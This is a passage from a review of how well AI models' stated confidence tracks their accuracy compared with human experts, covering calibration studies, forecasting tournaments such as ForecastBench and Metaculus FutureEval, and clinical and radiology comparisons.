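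The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated 1 and about 80% of the time on questions they rated 5. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more informative. A laboratory that acted only on predictions with the top feasibility rating would therefore be right more often with the experts, but not with the models.

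Sehwag and colleagues call this strong calibration in the experts and poor calibration in the models. But a rating of 5 isn't a probability, so the experts mostly showed discrimination. To see how much, suppose they had used only the ratings 1 and 5. With an overall accuracy of 20%, 20 of every 100 answers would then be rated 5, with 16 right and 4 wrong, and 80 would be rated 1, with 4 right and 76 wrong. That gives a type-2 AUC of 0.875, compared with about 0.5 for the models.

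Someone with the results could fix the calibration of the experts' ratings by relabelling 5 as "80%" and 1 as "5%". Relabelling the models' ratings would turn all of them into "20%", which is calibrated but useless.

The questions contained clues to their difficulty. The models were more accurate on questions that experts rated as more feasible, so the experts could tell better than the models which of the models' predictions to trust.

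The 80% figure comes from a minority of the questions. At most about a fifth of the experts' answers can have had the top rating, or their overall accuracy would have been above 20%. The study also predates the current models, and the newest it tested were of the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 generation.

### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found it in language models too. In a preregistered study of 11 models and six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and underconfident on simple science questions and SAT reading questions.

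The hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. It doesn't require people to have an inflated view of themselves. Someone who always says they are 80% confident is underconfident by 15 points on a test where they get 95% right and overconfident by 20 points on one where they get 60% right.

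Difficulty also depends on which model is answering. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, got 97% of the LSAT puzzles right with an average confidence of 82%. GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%. On the same test, o3 was underconfident and GPT-4o was overconfident.

To control difficulty, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and state how sure it is that the guess is within five years. Official life tables give the true chance that the guess falls in that range, which is an advantage over ordinary tests, where each answer is either right or wrong.

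When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their real chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and their real chance was 92.0%. The real chance rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

LifeEval also produced models with nearly equal scores and very different calibration. The best possible score, from ideal guesses, is 56.8%.

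| Model | Real chance of being right | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |

The five reasoning models in the study had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Part of this advantage may come from memorization, since about 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and half of o3's showed strong signs that the model had learned the life tables in training. The two Claude reasoning models showed almost no such signs, and their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than any chat model's, though GPT-4o's was close at 0.085.

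Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence, however. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which letting models reason longer made them more overconfident, because their accuracy fell and their confidence didn't. That study changed the amount of reasoning, while Michael and colleagues compared different models, so both results can be right. The review also cites work in which larger models showed the hard-easy effect and smaller ones were overconfident on everything.

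Michael and colleagues tested no people and took the human pattern from earlier research. Two 2025 studies tested both people and models. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found people much less overconfident than any model of similar accuracy. People put their chance of being right at 50% on nearly 35% of answers. They were badly overconfident when they claimed to be 100% sure, but their bias, unlike the models', shrank as their certainty fell. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's and only weakly related to accuracy. It also found that asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on hard tasks.

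The average overconfidence of 9 points therefore depends partly on the mix of questions. With more science questions and fewer logic puzzles, the same 11 models would not have looked overconfident. Comparing a model's overconfidence with an expert's means little unless both answered the same questions.

### Difficulty changes the type-2 AUC too

The type-2 AUC also depends on how hard the questions are, even for someone with perfect self-knowledge. Suppose a person either knows the answer to a yes-or-no question or guesses, and can always tell which they are doing. They state 100% confidence when they know and 50% when they guess, so they are perfectly calibrated. If they know 80 of 100 answers, they get 90 right, and their type-2 AUC is 0.944. If they know only 20, they get 60 right, and it is 0.667, because most of their right answers are lucky guesses, which have the same 50% confidence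 as their wrong answers.

Servajean and Servajean recommend a measure from psychology that allows for this. It starts from d′, the standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who recognises 84% of positive reviews and wrongly calls 16% of negative reviews positive has a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the person gave. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 if the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. If meta-d′ were 1.3 in this example, the ratio would be 0.65.

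GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 each answered at least 10,000 questions on each of three tasks: telling positive from negative sentences, telling speech from writing, and detecting whether a "the" had been deleted. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings were informative but never ideal.

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the type-2 AUC changed from task to task along with d′, while the ratio didn't change significantly. In one comparison, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher type-2 AUC than Mistral telling speech from writing because its task was easier, but its ratio was lower.

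The ratio suits questions with two possible answers and assumes that the evidence behind the answers follows normal distributions. Recent research has also questioned whether it is fully independent of difficulty. For open questions, it is safer to compare the type-2 AUC of people and models on the same questions and to report the accuracy of each alongside it.

### A good average over a bad subject

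A model's overall type-2 AUC can hide a subject in which its confidence doesn't help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and grouped the questions into six subject areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a type-2 AUC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 for applied and professional questions, and 0.485, no better than chance, for natural science.

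The 95% interval for natural science was very narrow, from 0.470 to 0.497. That would happen if the model gave its top confidence to every wrong answer and to about 97% of the right ones, in which case its confidence would give a scientist no warning of its mistakes.

Gemini's gap between subjects is larger than chance would explain, but its run was incomplete, with 981 questions, and the profiles of individual models are mostly unreliable. Cacioli split the questions into random halves and compared each model's pattern across subjects in the two halves. The typical correlation was 0.16. The overall type-2 AUCs were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves. Averaged over all 33 models, confidence was most informative for applied questions (0.750) and least informative for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655).

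The main obstacle to estimating type-2 AUC is a shortage of wrong answers. Half of the combinations of model and subject had 20 or fewer. More accurate models make fewer errors, so it takes more questions to measure how well their confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The atlas also shows that two models can improve their type-2 AUC for different reasons. Google's Gemma rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence, but it was just as confident in its remaining errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between versions 4.1 and 4.5. The newer version still missed most of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence, but average confidence in those wrong answers fell from 89% to 81%.

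Processing errors can also produce a false profile. In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B had a type-2 AUC of 0.530. The software had entered a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find one in the model's reply, which happened for 980 of 1,500 answers. On the 518 answers with a genuine confidence, the AUC was 0.800.

In one medical study, a model was underconfident overall but overconfident in some cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, on 45 invented descriptions of patients whose memory problems pointed to either Alzheimer's disease or depression. Each description was used in three differently worded prompts. In the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%. Its type-2 AUC was 0.876, and its ECE was 0.151,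 equal to the gap between accuracy and average confidence.

In the nine trials with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's disease and some conflicting signs, the model was right four times, with an average confidence of 72.8%. It mistook Alzheimer's disease for depression. A doctor who raised all of the model's confidence ratings to correct the overall gap would have made its overconfidence in these trials worse.

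The study is a small pilot in which the model made only seven errors, five of them in that one group, so the type-2 AUC of 0.876 is a rough estimate. The model's Brier score of 0.077 is worse than the 0.061 it would have scored by stating 93.5% confidence every time.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known public figures on stated confidence come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test gives each model's accuracy and, for nearly all models, a root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points. In late November 2026, the first-place model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The next two models had nearly the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51.

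A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, shown in the last column of the table.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Third place, November 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
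| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

The first-placed model's error is less than half of o1's, but mostly because it gets more answers right. Its advantage over a model that is always certain is little bigger than o1's was. The second-placed model is an exception.

Even a low calibration error may not mean that a model knows which of its answers are right. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined o3's error of 34. Random confidence figures between 0% and 100% would have given 36. The model's stated confidence was spread almost evenly over that range, and a plot showed no clear relationship between confidence and accuracy. Han and colleagues note that on a test where models mostly fail, lower confidence by itself reduces the error.

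The researchers then gave the models GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models almost always solve. o1 was right 96.4% of the time and its stated confidence was 100%, for a calibration error of 4. The same near-certainty had given it an error of 83 on the hard exam. o3 was right 96.7% of the time but had an error of 24 because it was underconfident. When the researchers also asked o3 to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9, although it gave no explanation.

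The way the exam's questions were selected also makes models look overconfident. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam made of those 100 questions, the model would be 90% confident and always wrong. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which were not used to choose the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

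Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, since they penalise a model for being sure of a correct answer. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers have since corrected and replaced questions, most recently in September 2026.

The leaderboard lists only models. An expert taking the same exam would face questions from dozens of fields outside their own. They might be as overconfident as the models, or they might state 5% confidence in most of their answers.

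## AI and human forecasters compared by the Brier score

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems state numerical probabilities, which the organisers score once the outcomes are known. This fixes the main fault of comparing forecasters by AUC, because Assessor B, who ranked cases well but overstated every risk, would score badly. But the score is still a single number, and it depends on which people took part, what information they had and how the organisers adjust for question difficulty.

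### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that generates new questions automatically and scores the forecasts as events unfold. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One question was whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster before 2025.

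The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, on each of a set of questions they answered in July 2024. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports Brier scores from that round of 0.111 for the superforecasters, 0.133 for the best AI system and 0.145 for members of the public.

AI systems entered since then have answered different questions, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. For market questions, they subtract the Brier score that the market price itself would have earned. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the published code and data to show each step for the superforecasters:

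1. Their Brier score on the 57 market questions with known outcomes is 0.0830, and the market's is 0.1003. The difference is −0.0173.
2. The organisers add the market's average score over all the questions in the pool, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. That gives 0.0596.
3. They convert the result to the Brier Index, which gives 75.6.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the index as

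Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right, because a forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would be on the right side of 50% every time but score only 51.

Because of the square root, the index for a single question depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it isn't strictly proper. The organisers first described it as strictly proper, but after a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that this was an error and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking.

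### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, a company whose software searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. The one-sided p-value is the probability that a gap at least as large as the measured one would appear by chance if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

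Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for a named AI system. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because dataset questions depend largely on looking up data and base rates, which gives language models an advantage. But Cassi's lead is small compared with the uncertainty. On the adjusted scale, where lower is better, Dominus puts Cassi at −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters at −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016).

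The organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and they say that the statistical link between those predictions and today's questions becomes less reliable with time. They also say that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than an AI lead. A p-value of 0.14 is weak support even for parity, since failing to find a gap does not show that none exists.

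AI models reached parity with human forecasters earlier than the institute's central projection, though within its interval. Kučinskas and colleagues had extended the trend in the best models' scores and got March 2027 using the Brier score and May 2027 using the Brier Index. The dates differ, even though they came from the same forecasts, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

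### Metaculus professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a tournament series called FutureEval in which AI bots and professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method for the first 2026 season. The organisers picked the ten best bots using questions that the Pros didn't answer, which avoids choosing winners after seeing the results. They then compared the bots' combined forecasts with those of ten Pros on 99 other questions. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, but the Pros could see and discuss one another's.

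The score for a question is logarithmic:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened).

A negative average means that the bots gave the actual outcomes less probability than the Pros did. The last column of the table converts each average into a more familiar form. The conversion is only a guide because the averages include numeric questions, which use probability densities.

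| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability where the Pros gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros' lead of 0.26 points per question was far from significant (two-sided p = 0.935). The spring p-value of 0.247 was one-sided, equivalent to about 0.49 two-sided. The further narrowing between spring and summer could also be chance (p = 0.784). The large change came earlier, between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

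The bots that nearly tied the Pros were a select team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros. Individual Pros also did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot, and in the spring nine of the ten did.

An average near zero can also come from opposite results that offset each other. In the spring, the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between question types, since only nine questions were multiple-choice.

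*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, in late August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing systems.

### Equal scores, different skills

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score but differ in what they know and in how trustworthy their probabilities are, because better resolution can make up for worse calibration. Suppose three forecasters answer the same 200 questions, and 100 of the events happen. Each forecaster divides the questions into a likelier half and a less likely half and gives the same probability to every question within a half.

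| | Calibrated forecaster | Cautious forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the likelier half | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of that half that happened | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Forecast for the less likely half | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of that half that happened | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Resolution | 0.0400 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
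| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Log score | 0.611 | 0.612 | 0.655 |
| Average forecast for events that happened, minus average for the rest | 16 points | 10 points | 40 points |

All three forecasters have a Brier score of 0.21 and a Brier Index of 54.2. The calibrated forecaster's probabilities can't improve without new information. The other two are better at separating events that happen from events that don't, and recalibration would lower their Brier scores to 0.1875. Without recalibration, someone who acts only on probabilities of 65% or more would never act on the cautious forecaster's predictions.

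A logarithmic score doesn't solve this. On the Metaculus scale, the cautious forecaster would trail the calibrated one by 0.13 points per question, half the gap between bots and Pros in the summer. The overconfident forecaster would trail by 4.4 points.

Neither the July announcement from ForecastBench nor the spring report from Metaculus separates calibration from discrimination for AI systems and human experts.

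Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, the best published comparison of this kind, is now two years old. It compared nine top bots with ten Pro forecasters on 113 questions in the third quarter of 2024 and found that the bots were worse at both calibration and discrimination. The bots made far fewer forecasts below 20% than the Pros. Their average forecast was 21 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, a smaller gap than the Pros had, and the analysts concluded that the bots knew less.

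The bots may well have known less, but that difference doesn't prove it. In the table, the cautious forecaster has the better AUC but the smaller difference, 10 points against 16, because forecasts close to 50% shrink the difference regardless of how much the forecaster knows. A reliability diagram and the AUC together would distinguish caution from ignorance.

### Correcting a model that hedges

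Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, report that language models' forecasts of events are too cautious. For example, a model might give 60% when the true chance is 85%. The models in the previous section made the opposite error and were often too sure of their own answers. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes the excess caution. Changing the prompt made little difference.

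In their system, the AIA Forecaster, several agents independently search the news and each produce a forecast. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among the forecasts, runs further searches to settle them and produces one probability. Platt scaling then moves that probability away from 50%. Alur and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to extremizing, an older technique for sharpening the combined forecasts of groups of people. If the correction doubles the log odds, for example, 60% becomes 69%, 85% becomes 97% and 10% becomes 1.2%.

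On ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues' forecaster had a Brier score of 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with the best search method, both without the supervisor's reconciliation or the correction. The full system scored 0.1076 on the July 2024 questions, so the last two stages together seem to have lowered the score by about 0.006, somewhat less than search did. These figures don't show how much of that came from the correction, although Alur and colleagues say that simple extremizing is often enough for large gains.

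The correction is safe only while the models remain underconfident. If a newer model were already calibrated, the correction would make it overconfident, like the overconfident forecaster in the table. People who build bots for Metaculus disagree about whether to make this kind of adjustment.

The full system's Brier score was 0.1076 and the superforecasters' was 0.1110, a difference that is not statistically significant. The system made its forecasts after the events, with its searches limited to earlier articles, so leaks are a concern. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained later information. A manual check of 502 search records found 25 leaks, 16 of which their automatic detector had caught.

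### When the forecaster can see the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system that copies this price has the market's calibration and discrimination, so it can score well and look well calibrated without forecasting anything. The organisers found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

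Dominus measured how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts, using baseline models that ForecastBench runs with and without the price on the same questions. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

Dominus's main result is that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. This slightly overstates the failure, because the test compares each entry with the price on the day the forecast was due, which is more accurate than the price in the prompt (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843). An entry that only copied the price in the prompt would therefore tend to lose. Against the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard,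 or 75%, scored no better than copying.

Cassi and the superforecasters are the two strongest exceptions. Both beat the later price when Dominus tested them on their own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had already singled them out, so these tests are fairer than tests of the best two picked from 527. The superforecasters saw the market price too, and one wrote that 36% seemed about right.

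*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measures how much adding a forecast to the market price improves predictions of the outcome. Forecasts from leading language models improved the log score by about 0.001 per question, and this gain didn't grow between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09, equivalent to giving the actual outcome roughly 9% more probability. The human figure comes from one round and 23 people. The AI data end before the July finding, and specialised systems with search tools did modestly better than the language models alone. Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems.

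Alur and colleagues provide evidence that a specialised system can add information to market prices. On 76 market questions, their forecaster had a Brier score of 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the forecaster scored worse than the price, 0.1258 to 0.1106, but combining the two gave a better score than the price alone.

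The organisers told Dominus that they score tournament entries against the later price because those entries can use tools and extra information. They also publish a separate leaderboard that leaves out models given the price. Dominus proposes drawing the copier's score as a line on the main leaderboard, which would take little work and would show readers where added skill begins.

### A human record from 2024

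Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, has been the most persistent critic of the claim that AI forecasters match human ones. It has a commercial interest in the dispute, but several of its criticisms concern study design and can be checked.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from one exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although research on forecasting tournaments shows that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, adds that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure, and that about eight people answered each one, while the company normally uses at least 16. AI developers now know the sources and format of the dataset questions and can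 prepare for them.

These conditions probably worsened the superforecasters' score. The institute had already disclosed the age of the human data, and it promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that repeating the same design would fix the data's age only temporarily. The Metaculus tournaments address part of the objection, since their Pros take part every season and can discuss the questions. In July, Good Judgment cited those tournaments as evidence of a large human lead, but that lead has since shrunk to almost nothing in the spring and summer results.

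Good Judgment also said in April that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', 0.059 against 0.039. These are adjusted scores, so the percentage depends on the constant the organisers add. By August that constant had risen because the newer questions were harder. With the August constant, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.079 and 0.060, a gap of 33%. The higher constant also lowered the superforecasters' market index from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed.

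The company also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market in predicting Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, the company's superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% probability, while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, so the 100% forecast earned the best possible score. But one cut can't show that 100% was the right probability, and a calibrated forecaster could reasonably have given 93%.

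### Questions that nobody has tested well

ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions, though its organisers planned to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026. Its questions cover periods from a week to ten years, and by April 2026 only a fraction had resolved, mostly short-term and dataset questions. Metaculus includes numeric and multiple-choice questions, but its seasons last only months. The calibration of these AI systems on five- or ten-year forecasts is therefore almost unknown.

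Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench doesn't test how well forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives, and that no benchmark tests whether an AI system can decide which questions are worth asking. In the company's trials, language models wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI systems at least as good as top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists three kinds of question for which this is unproven. The first is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and its experts told Alexander that the systems probably still trail the best superforecasters.

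The second kind is causal. A party might win because the economy is already bad, so a correct conditional forecast wouldn't show whether its victory does any damage. We never observe what would have happened otherwise, so there is no outcome to score. Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times.

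The third is the progress of AI itself, which both human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it then solved one. A single surprise does not prove miscalibration, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Repeated errors in the same direction are much stronger evidence, and a good average score on elections and share prices would not reveal these errors.

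## What studies must show before a model is called expert-level

Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities from both people and machines and score them by the same rule. Studies that compare a model with doctors or scientists seldom do this. Many count correct diagnoses, some ask experts to choose between two options, and others compare a model's percentages with an expert's rough categories. "Expert-level" can therefore mean that the model ranks cases as well as experts do, that its probabilities are as accurate as theirs, or that acting on its output leads to equally good decisions. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

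### Accuracy on written cases

Comparisons of language models with clinicians nearly always score accuracy. Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 such comparisons covering 4,762 cases. Most counted how often the correct diagnosis came first or appeared in a short list. Two reported an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, one reported an AUC, and none reported calibration. The reviewers rated 20 of the 30 studies at high risk of bias. Their finding that clinicians were usually more accurate is out of date, because most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but prominent recent studies still count correct answers.

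Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors in six experiments. *Science* published the study in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, without the word "superhuman". The strongest experiment used the real records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The model and two doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. With only the triage notes, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. On admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors.

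This is good evidence that the model's lists were at least as good as the doctors'. But the lists contained no probabilities. Brodeur and colleagues also acknowledge that emergency decisions often concern who needs care first, where patients should go and what to do immediately. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release that described the lists as "emergency room decisions".

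In some studies, the correct answer is an expert opinion. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, asked eleven models and eight clinicians to sort 30 invented patients into three classes of heart risk. A committee of cardiologists set the correct classes using a European guideline. The best model agreed with the committee more closely than the typical clinician did, with a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.69 against 0.52, although the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Applying a guideline's classes correctly is useful, but invented patients have no real outcomes, so the study couldn't show whether anyone's risk estimates were right. Ten of the eleven models put patients in too low a class more often than too high. For the 20 patients covered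 by the guideline's risk formula, the researchers also entered the facts the models had extracted into the formula, and agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90.

### Extra positive cases and average readers

In studies where radiologists read a prepared set of images, disease is usually far more common than in a clinic. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of such studies, found a median of 48 patients with the disease and 38 without it, which would be a base rate of about 56%. Positive predictive values are therefore much higher than in ordinary screening, even if the AUC is the same. Readers who expect disease in half the cases will probably state higher probabilities than they would at work, so the study can't measure their everyday calibration.

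The study design may also affect whether the AI or the radiologists perform better. Of the 14 mammography studies that Ciurescu and colleagues combined, only three give an AUC for radiologists. On a set with extra cancers, one AI system had an AUC of 0.840, compared with an average of 0.814 for 101 radiologists. In an ordinary screening population, another system had an AUC of 0.830 and the radiologists 0.930. Castelo Branco, Franco and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, report that both found about two thirds of the cancers in that population, but the AI's specificity was 81% and the radiologists' was 97%. Part of this gap may be artificial, because the radiologists' own readings determined which women had further tests. In the third study, also of a screening population, the AI had the higher AUC, 0.800 to 0.740. Three studies of different systems can't isolate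 the effect of extra cancers, but they give no reason to assume that an AI that outperforms radiologists on a prepared set will also do so in screening.

The result also depends on which radiologists the model is compared with. The system that beat the average of 101 radiologists did not beat the best of them. In another study that Castelo Branco and colleagues describe, an AI system had an AUC of 0.778, compared with 0.564 for a junior radiologist and 0.904 for a senior breast specialist.

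### Choosing between two abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces a forced-choice test called BrainBench. Each item shows the original abstract of a neuroscience paper and a version with altered results, and the test-taker picks the original. The language models tested, some of them quite small, averaged 81.4%. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% when the researchers counted only the answers with the highest self-rated expertise.

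As in any forced-choice test, the 81.4% is the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly. It involves no base rate and gives no probability for a single case. Both versions in a pair also describe the same experiment, so a model could choose correctly in every pair and still be unable to separate true abstracts from altered ones across different experiments, which a high AUC would require.

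Luo and colleagues call both the models and the experts "calibrated", meaning that answers given with more confidence were right more often, which is discrimination rather than calibration. They measured a model's confidence by how much more probable one text was than the other under the model, which doesn't give a percentage to compare with the share of correct answers.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed text also did very well on the test. The predictions are still accurate, but this result suggests that the models made them differently from the experts, so the models' lead may not extend to other scientific tasks. On SciPredict, for example, experts and newer models were about equally accurate, but only the experts could tell which of their predictions to trust.

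### A language model and two intensive-care specialists

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, September 2026) used predictions given as probabilities and tested calibration, discrimination and decisions together. The study covered 216 consecutive patients at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey, who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Some patients with this kind of bleed later develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the brain that typically begins 3 to 14 days after the bleed and is hard for doctors to predict.

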